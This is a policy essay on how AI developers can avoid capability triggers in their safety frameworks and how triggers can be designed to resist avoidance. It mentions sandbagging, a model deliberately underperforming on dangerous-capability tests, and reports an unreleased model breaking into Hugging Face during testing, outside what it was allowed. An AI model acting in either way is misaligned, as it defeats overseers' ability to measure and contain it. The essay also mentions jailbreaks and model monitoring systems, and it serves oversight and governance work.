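# How AI Developers Can Avoid Capability Triggers, and How to Design Triggers That Are Hard to Avoid

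## What capability triggers are and what they oblige developers to do

A capability trigger is a rule that puts an obligation on an AI developer once somebody judges that one of its models has a named dangerous capability, such as the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rule applies. The triggered obligation is what the developer must then do: strengthen safeguards, limit who may use the model, or pause. Developers write most of these rules themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks.

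METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now affect them, and OpenAI (2026) publishes a second document to show how its practices match requirements in California and the European Union.

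Safeguards and pauses cost money, and the developer who would pay for them usually runs the tests that determine whether they are required. This allows trigger avoidance, which is any act or omission that keeps an obligation from applying without making the model less capable or less dangerous. How a developer can avoid a trigger depends on how the rule is structured.

### If X, then Y, and otherwise wait

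A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the basic form of the commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready.

The primer's worked example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Under Y, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

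Each part addresses a weakness in the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even if a model resisted every jailbreak, someone who stole its weights could train the refusals away.

The delay clause gives developers a reason to follow the rule. In the primer's version, a developer who can't manage both parts of Y should not deploy or even store the model. A company can't train a model without storing it, so this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that X is near. A developer that has neglected its safeguards therefore loses time, which may be its most valuable resource in a competitive industry.

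The conditional form is appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can sign up to the same text. Those who expect the capability soon get real safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. But the conditional form also lets a developer avoid the safeguards without breaking its promise, as long as nobody establishes that the capability exists.

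### The chain from threat to release

Between a worry about bioweapons and a decision to release a model lie several steps, and the novice example can carry us through them.

The first step is to describe the threat. In this case, it is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the know-how an experienced adviser could supply. If a model can supply that know-how, many more people could attempt an attack.

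Next, the developer turns the threat into a threshold, a statement about what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done anyway, and OpenAI fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each new model with the last one, and a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in danger without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach in its threshold for novel weapons, where the example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

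Then comes the evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. Ideally one would recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, for obvious reasons. The Carnegie primer goes through the substitutes, roughly in order of falling cost:

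- Participants attempt laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans. This is informative, slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises participants over a chat channel. This measures no actual model, but it shows where novices get stuck, and the transcripts can become questions for a quicker test.
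- The model answers questions about biology and chemistry. When the primer appeared, most evaluations were of this simple kind.

The simpler tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Answering questions is easier than guiding a person through an attack, so a model that really can't answer them is unlikely to be able to guide an attack. A model that answers well may or may not be dangerous, and the developer then needs a harder test to find out. OpenAI's procedure follows this pattern. The company runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may be near the threshold. It can then order "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help.

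Even with a test score, somebody has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, and OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence. A reader of the raw test scores could hardly have predicted two announcements from 2026. In August, after a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model named Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. In November Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model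 did not meet the same threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the assessment concerned one model and the determination concerned the direction of the company's research.

If a model meets the trigger, the obligation applies, and someone must decide whether the safeguards are good enough before the model is released. Release can happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public use. A rule that applies only to public release does not cover the earlier stages.

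The table shows who decides at each step in the two frameworks that spell this out most fully.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, approves the threat models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy; the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
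| Evaluation | Company staff, with outside testers where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them | Company experts, with outside parties "as appropriate" |
| Judgement | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Obligation | The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Release | Company leadership, which may reject the group's advice; a board committee oversees | The same two officers; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests largely on competitors' models posing similar risks |

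Every deciding body in the table belongs to the developer or its governance structure, and outsiders take part mostly by invitation. Anthropic does commit to an external review of its risk report in two situations. The first is when the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions, though Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets these conditions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, itself part of Anthropic's governance, asks for a review, which may be public or private.

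### Elicitation, and what a failed test shows

When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the result is convenient for its developer because no obligation follows. It therefore matters a lot how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, through better prompts, extra tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation.

The same model can appear weak or highly capable depending on this effort. One simple technique is best-of-N, which lets the model try a task N times and keeps the best attempt. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows one attempt would report a 10% success rate. An attacker who allows ten independent attempts and can recognise a good answer would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one success.

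OpenAI aims to test what a real adversary could get a model to do. It uses the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even so, it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better techniques after the test. This seems right, and it means that a test can show that a model has a capability but can only give evidence that it lacks one.

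How much more likely depends on the test's power to find what is there. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let s be the probability that the test reveals the capability if the model has it. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

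In an invented example where p is 30%, a model that fails to show the capability on a thorough test, which catches nine capable models in ten, still has about a 4% chance of having it. If the test is weak, meaning that it is unlikely to find a capability that is there, and catches only four in ten, the chance is about 20%. A developer using either test can truthfully report that its model did not show the capability, and an outsider who sees only that result can't tell which test was used.

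Developers can elicit a model's capabilities weakly without meaning to. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Its policy page still includes this admission, along with the company's view that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). METR found commitments to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks it compared, so readers have less to hold developers to in the other five.

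Test scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and OpenAI lists as an area for study. It may also do well only because it memorised similar questions from its training data. As models improve, easy tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its AI-research thresholds was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

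### What three developers promise at each level

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The novice threshold is the High level for biology. A model that reaches it needs strong security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. At Critical, the obligation begins during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. These terms come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

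Anthropic's commitments have become looser. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that form of commitment in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. For the first threshold, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests and security controls. It explicitly promises delay only for models past the automated-research threshold,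 and only if it has a clear lead or all competitors at that level also have strong safety measures. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR used in its comparison, sets levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The level closest to the novice threshold is reached when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add to expected harm at severe scale. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The Carnegie primer describes an earlier version, under which the company itself chose safeguards case by case at each level and could pause or use "additional protocols" such as more precise tests.

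### Four ways to avoid a trigger

A developer can keep an obligation from applying in four ways. It can leave models or capabilities out of its evaluations, so that no evidence of X ever exists. It can make the results look reassuring by eliciting capabilities weakly or by requiring a high score before a model counts as having X. It can schedule tests and releases so that the model is already in use by the time the obligation would apply. And it can change the rule, by raising the threshold or weakening the obligations that follow from crossing it. Any developer that writes its own framework can do this last one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out to readers who had taken the earlier commitments as binding that Anthropic has always been able to revise it.

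## Working out when avoiding a trigger pays

A developer that avoids a trigger saves the cost of the obligation but risks releasing a dangerous model without protection. A short calculation with a few quantities can show whether this trade is good for the developer. The calculation assumes that the developer counts only its own costs. This is unfair to most developers, but it shows what the trigger gives them an incentive to do, apart from any moral concerns they have.

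### Four quantities

Suppose a developer has a new model, and nobody has tested it against the novice bioweapons threshold.

- q is the chance that the model is over the threshold.
- K is the cost of the triggered obligation, including safeguards, delay and lost sales.
- L is the loss that the developer itself bears, on average, if an over-threshold model ships without safeguards. Lawsuits, departing customers and an emergency withdrawal all count. Harm to other people doesn't, unless the developer ends up paying for it.
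- t is the cost of a test.

Assume that the safeguards remove L, that the test always gives the right answer, and that the developer keeps its promises. Assume also that the duty arises only once the developer knows that the model is over the threshold. A developer that doesn't test then expects to lose qL. One that tests honestly pays t for the test and has a chance q of having to pay K, so it expects to lose t + qK. Testing is cheaper only if

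t < q(L − K).

If K is at least as large as L, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no test that costs anything is worth running.

Suppose q = 0.2, K = 100, L = 60 and t = 2, where all the figures are invented and K, L and t are in millions of dollars. Not testing costs 0.2 × 60 = 12, and testing costs 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22, so the developer saves 10 by not testing. Installing the safeguards without testing would cost the full 100. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

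| Invented case | Not testing | Honest testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 | 22 |
| The test is free (t = 0) | 12 | 20 |
| The model is probably over the threshold (q = 0.8) | 48 | 82 |
| The obligation is cheaper (K = 40) | 12 | 10 |
| The developer's own loss is larger (L = 150) | 30 | 22 |

Making the test free barely helps, because most of the cost of testing comes from what the developer might find out. A higher q gives the developer more reason to avoid testing. As long as K exceeds L, the developer has the most reason not to test the models that most need it. Honest testing costs less than avoidance only if K falls below 50 or L rises above 110.

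A rule that requires a test but doesn't specify how good it must be leaves much of the problem in place. If the test has probability s of revealing a capability that is present, the expected cost of testing is t + q[sK + (1 − s)L]. The developer's expected cost is 21.2 with the thorough test from the earlier example (s = 0.9) and 17.2 with the weak one (s = 0.4), even if both tests cost the same to run.

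### Duties that attach to knowledge

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study the same problem in ordinary products. They model firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If the law makes a firm disclose whatever it learns, the firm can't keep quiet about a bad result, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for it. In the extreme case, firms know too little to have anything to disclose. Either a mandatory or a voluntary regime can leave society better off in their model, depending on whether the benefit of the extra testing under the voluntary regime outweighs the harm from firms hiding bad results.

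In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms do run some tests even when disclosure is mandatory, because customers pay more for a product they know to be safe. The four-quantity calculation leaves out this benefit. If a clean result is worth B to the developer, testing is worthwhile when t < q(L − K) + (1 − q)B, and with the original figures B would have to exceed 12.5. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can prove its result, for instance by having a reputable independent body vouch for it. B is probably much smaller for a developer that runs its own tests and whose customers can't tell a thorough test from a weak one.

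In their model, a firm also loses little by staying silent. Under mandatory disclosure, customers infer that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume its product carries average risk. A safety framework that imposes nothing on an untested AI model is even more lenient, whereas one that treated the model as over the threshold would impose K on a developer that hadn't tested.

Liability could raise L. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, Polinsky and Shavell find that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Customers receive compensation whatever they knew, and the firm builds what it learns into its prices. This result probably doesn't fully apply to a bioweapon, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, which is the most it can lose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI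 Development* (2019) gives more reasons to expect L to be small. Customers know little about how risky an AI system is, so they can't pay less for a dangerous one or put pressure on a careless company.

Regulators could make the test compulsory, but they rarely know enough to control perfectly what firms find out. If they could, mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) finds that environmental law fails to require companies to assess the harm they may do, and burdens those that assess it with additional regulation. This is much like a capability trigger that depends on what a developer knows.

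### Pressure inside one developer

The best evidence that developers feel this incentive comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes working under the earlier version, whose higher thresholds concerned weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to be able to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

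In the calculation's terms, q was substantial and K was enormous. Karnofsky thought that declaring a crossing could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little discernible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

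Karnofsky had an interest in saying that the old policy badly distorted judgement, because he had been pushing for about a year to loosen it. But few companies would choose to publicise that their risk assessments were under pressure, which makes the admission more believable. The claim that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because it comes from someone who was under that pressure. GovAI also describes the incentive not to declare a crossing, but it is reporting one of Anthropic's own justifications for the rewrite, so this isn't independent confirmation. GovAI does identify a related incentive in the old policy's escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar protections. A company relying on such a clause would have reason to argue that its own model added little to the total risk.

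Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the episode. Karnofsky argues that honest risk reports are easier to write when their conclusions won't have dire consequences. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by the blogger thezvi, relays the argument that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause, it has shown that self-governance failed, though gracefully. Both seem partly right. Lowering K makes honesty easier, but the simplest way to lower K is to promise less, and then the assumption that the safeguards remove L may no longer hold.

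The pressure to avoid a trigger seems to have been weaker when the developer could afford the obligation. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse without having established that its model had passed the threshold. It says it did this at reasonable cost to the company, but warns that one company might be unable to reach higher levels of protection alone. This fits the calculation, although two episodes at one unusually safety-minded developer can't prove much.

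### What an obligation costs

OpenAI has published a rare figure for part of K. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a new system that monitors models as they work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small chunks of text that a model processes) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need more computing power. OpenAI estimates the system's overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between workloads.

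Constantin overstates this overhead by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work hypothetically used 30% of a company's computing power, the overhead would be 6% of the total. Still, the overhead is recurring and grows with use. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools.

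Delay may well cost a developer more than computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the figure. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Not all of this was due to a trigger, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

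Lost sales belong in K too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give full access to Astra's cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI regards sales of AI for defence against cyberattacks as a critical revenue stream. The restriction therefore applies to a capability that the company wants to sell, and K probably rises as that capability becomes more valuable.

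Despite these costs, OpenAI announced that Astra might have crossed the threshold. This is consistent with the calculation, since L must have looked larger after the break-in than before it, but OpenAI's staff may simply have thought that announcing it was the right thing to do.

### Avoidance without intent

So far the developer has been weighing up ignorance and choosing it. Nobody needs to make that choice for an obligation to go unapplied.

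A developer that underestimates q may skip a test even when honest testing pays, as it does for the cheaper obligation in the table (K = 40). If the developer sincerely believes that q is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, it will put the cost of not testing at 3 and the cost of testing at 4, and will skip the test. OpenAI made a similar error before the Hugging Face incident. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI saved the cost of monitoring that model, but nothing in this account suggests that this was the aim.

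Ambiguous results make a trigger even easier to avoid. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

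Interpreting evidence like this usually involves several judgements, such as whether the test was realistic, whether the score was high enough to matter, and whether a novice would really be held back without the model's help. Suppose that a declaration requires a "yes" on all three, and that a neutral reader would say "yes" to each 80% of the time. The chance of a declaration is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If pressure lowers each figure to 60%, the chance falls to about 22%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a modest bias at each step can more than halve the chance that the obligation applies, even if the people involved could defend every answer they gave.

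The same thing can happen with safeguards. Karnofsky warns that when the people who must implement a safeguard think it broadly unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. Outsiders judging a developer can therefore conclude less from evidence of good faith than they might hope, because sincere people can produce the same pattern of missing tests and reassuring readings as cynical ones.

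### Harm to others, staff and rivals

The largest omission from the calculation is harm to everyone else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an over-threshold model released without safeguards causes outsiders an average loss of 500. By not testing, the developer saves 10 and exposes other people to an expected loss of 0.2 × 500 = 100. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) argues that information about future dangerous capabilities is very valuable yet attracts very little investment. Most of the value goes to people who don't pay for the test, which helps to explain the low investment.

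Many people who work at AI companies care about those outsiders. If a developer counted some of the outside harm as its own loss, L would rise. In the example, a weight of just over a tenth would take L past 110 and make testing worthwhile. Karnofsky thinks that safety frameworks work mostly through staff who take them seriously. But safety motives can also discourage testing. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Staff who believe this will count a pause as a loss for safety as well as for profits, which raises K.

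Competition affects K more directly. Suppose that 60 of the original 100 is business that would go to rivals during a delay. If every rival faced the same obligation at the same time, K would fall to 40 and honest testing would be the better choice for the company. But in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, but accept that an oversight body would have to enforce them. Karnofsky believes that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so enforcement probably matters a great deal.

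Existing thresholds do not yet set a common minimum. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm to expect, so the same capability can meet OpenAI's threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, so a model with that capability would trigger nothing under it.

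## Testing less, testing late and timing releases

A capability trigger works only if somebody tests the right model for the right capability before the decision that the result should affect. A developer that controls the schedule can leave a capability untested, test an early version, or release the model before the results are in. It can also ship upgrades too small to require a new test, call a release a preview, or use a model internally under a rule that covers only public release. Most of these choices leave traces in public documents, but they all have innocent explanations too, so a short or late test isn't proof of avoidance.

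### Capabilities that nobody tests

A capability missing from the published tests is the easiest sign of reduced testing to find. Readers can spot it by comparing the capabilities listed in a developer's safety framework with the tests in its system card or model card (the report published with a model).

Safeguards may not take effect if the capability that triggers them goes untested, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should also have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, and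 that it had no robust way to test for that ability. On this reading, the safeguards can hardly become compulsory until OpenAI develops a test, which gives it little reason to hurry. The test may be missing simply because long-range autonomy is hard to measure. Two outside critics concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

A developer can also exempt a whole model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. If OpenAI had tested those models properly and found them below a threshold, GPT-4.1 was probably below it too. That is a better reason for skipping tests than for publishing nothing. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI,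 a security company, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. But that finding concerns the model's safeguards, not its abilities, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was close to a capability trigger.

The case of xAI, which makes the Grok models, clearly involved a trigger. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that carry out tasks on their own, which seems right. A developer can have good reasons for exempting narrow models, but it should write the exemption into the rule before it sees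 the score.

### Early versions and short tests

Developers often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and then continue training. The released model may have abilities that the checkpoint lacked. A sign of this practice is a system card that gives a version name or date that doesn't match the released model, or gives no version at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers state whether their results come from a version other than the released one and whether they left any earlier tests unreported. Testing early is often sensible, though, because a developer that waited for the final model before starting a slow laboratory study would have to delay the release or do without the results.

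Shortening the tests can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with six months for GPT-4, and reports some researchers' claim that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons. OpenAI responded that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models.

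Eight sources are fairly good evidence that testing time shrank, and OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict them. They aren't evidence that any model was over a threshold. GPT-4 came out before OpenAI had a safety framework, so no trigger explains its six months of testing. Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse. A few days may be enough for a set of biology questions, but not for a trial in which novices attempt lab work. In the invented example from the previous section, replacing the thorough test with the weak one saved the developer about $4 million in expected costs, before counting any gain from an earlier launch. So OpenAI had an incentive to cut the slow tests, but haste explains the reported facts equally well.

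### Late results and "preview" releases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking the company's public commitments. The six-page card appeared on 16 April. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series "generally available". Google was still calling the model a preview, although the public could already use it.

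Google also wrote in April that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". It dropped that promise from the opening note when it updated the card on 9 May, perhaps because it had decided to put the results in the card itself. A longer report followed in late June. By July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had counted 17 pages in Google's card, of which eight covered frontier risks and half a page covered outside testing.

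In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay a "failure to honour" Google's pledge at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model. Google may well have finished its tests before the launch and written them up slowly. Readers can't tell from a late report whether the tests were late or only the writing was, unless the developer also publishes the test dates. The lawmakers asked Google for those dates, and asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was over a threshold, so this looks like a dispute about publication rather than a case of trigger avoidance.

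Trigger designers need to account for previews, because a person who wants help with a weapon can get it from a preview as easily as from a finished product. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's "first external deployment", which should cover a public preview. A footnote exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the company judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This exception seems reasonable while the group stays small. Limited releases can also improve safety. Google DeepMind, for example, describes strengthening the safeguards on its Gemini 4 Argon model before making it broadly available.

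### Upgrades between tests

Most frameworks can't require full testing after every small change, so they need a rule for when to test again. Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires a new assessment of an upgraded model only if Google judges that the upgrade brings meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance, and that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under Google's earlier commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, the gain in performance was enough by itself to require a new assessment.

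Whether an upgrade requires a new test also depends on which earlier version the developer compares it with. Suppose that a model scored 80 when last tested, that the threshold is 100, and that a gain of 10 requires a new test (all invented figures). The developer then ships four upgrades that each add 6 points. If it compares each version with the one before, it never has to retest, even though the fourth upgrade scores 104. Comparing with the last tested version would require a new test at the second upgrade, which scores 92. Google uses the last tested version, which is safer.

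A rule can instead set a date, but developers may improve a model a lot between dates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that California and New York ask for quarterly summaries of risks from internal use but don't define which changes require an update between summaries. The EU rules require reassessment after a material change but let the company decide what is material. A designer could require a retest once a model has improved by a set amount since the last tested version or after a set period, whichever comes first. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting one large upgrade into several small ones.

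Some upgrades involve no new training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in February 2026 that a model's intelligence now depends on how much computing power a user applies to each question. He thinks developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing power and good supporting software. If they did, a later product that only used more computing power per answer might not need its own test. Zvi accepts part of this in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, but notes that working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the cost. A company that packages the method for everyone therefore makes a dangerous ability easier to reach.

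### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before the public sees it. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates and reports that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. A trigger that applies only on general release would not cover a model that its developer withholds because it considers the model too dangerous.

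When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google's framework requires safeguards on its use only if Google deploys it externally. The framework requires security for the model's weights during internal deployment as well. For the thresholds on automated AI research, the safeguards on use also cover "high-risk" internal deployment.

There is a reasonable case for treating staff differently, since a developer knows who they are and has to use a model to test it. But staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and may connect these versions to the company's code and training systems. Delaney and colleagues worry that employees could misuse such models and that the models could cause harm on their own. The Hugging Face break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

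Laws only partly close this gap. Laws in California and New York cover extensive internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines "extensively". A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would allow enforcement only after external release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), however, finds that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release.

Outsiders see almost no evidence of internal use unless the developer chooses to disclose when it began, usually in a system card published afterwards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use internally. A long gap between first internal use and release can mean patient testing or months of use without safeguards. OpenAI both tested GPT-4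 and used it internally during the six months before release. A trigger should require the main tests before staff begin to use a model widely, because the order of testing and use matters more than the length of the gap.

### How common are missing reports?

No one seems to have counted how often developers publish safety reports late, but a few surveys measure related problems. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that safety evaluations were disclosed for only four of 13 AI agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting on outside assessments is inconsistent and cites analyses that found the quality of this reporting had declined. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted documents due under EU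 rules, but these summarise training data rather than tests for dangerous capabilities.

Counting how often safety reports arrive late looks feasible. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines whether regulation delayed 375 releases by four developers between June 2018 and May 2026. Somebody could add to its data the date of each safety report and the model version it covers. This would show whether reports arrive late more often for the most capable models, as one would expect if developers were avoiding triggers, or equally often for all models.

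### Reading a release timeline

Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems, is a good worked example because the company gave two different explanations. The table lists the questions to ask about any release.

| Question | The Deep Think upgrade |
|---|---|
| Which rule was in force on the release date? | Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025. Gallagher quotes a duty to evaluate updates that bring "a material increase in performance" |
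| When could outsiders first use the model? | 12 February 2026, for subscribers to Google's Ultra plan and selected users of its developer interface |
| When did staff start using it? | Google's replies, as Gallagher reports them, give no date |
| Which version did the testers examine? | Google first pointed to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run additional ones |
| How much had the model improved since the last published tests? | From 31.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles |
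| When did risk results appear? | None at release; a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro came a week later |
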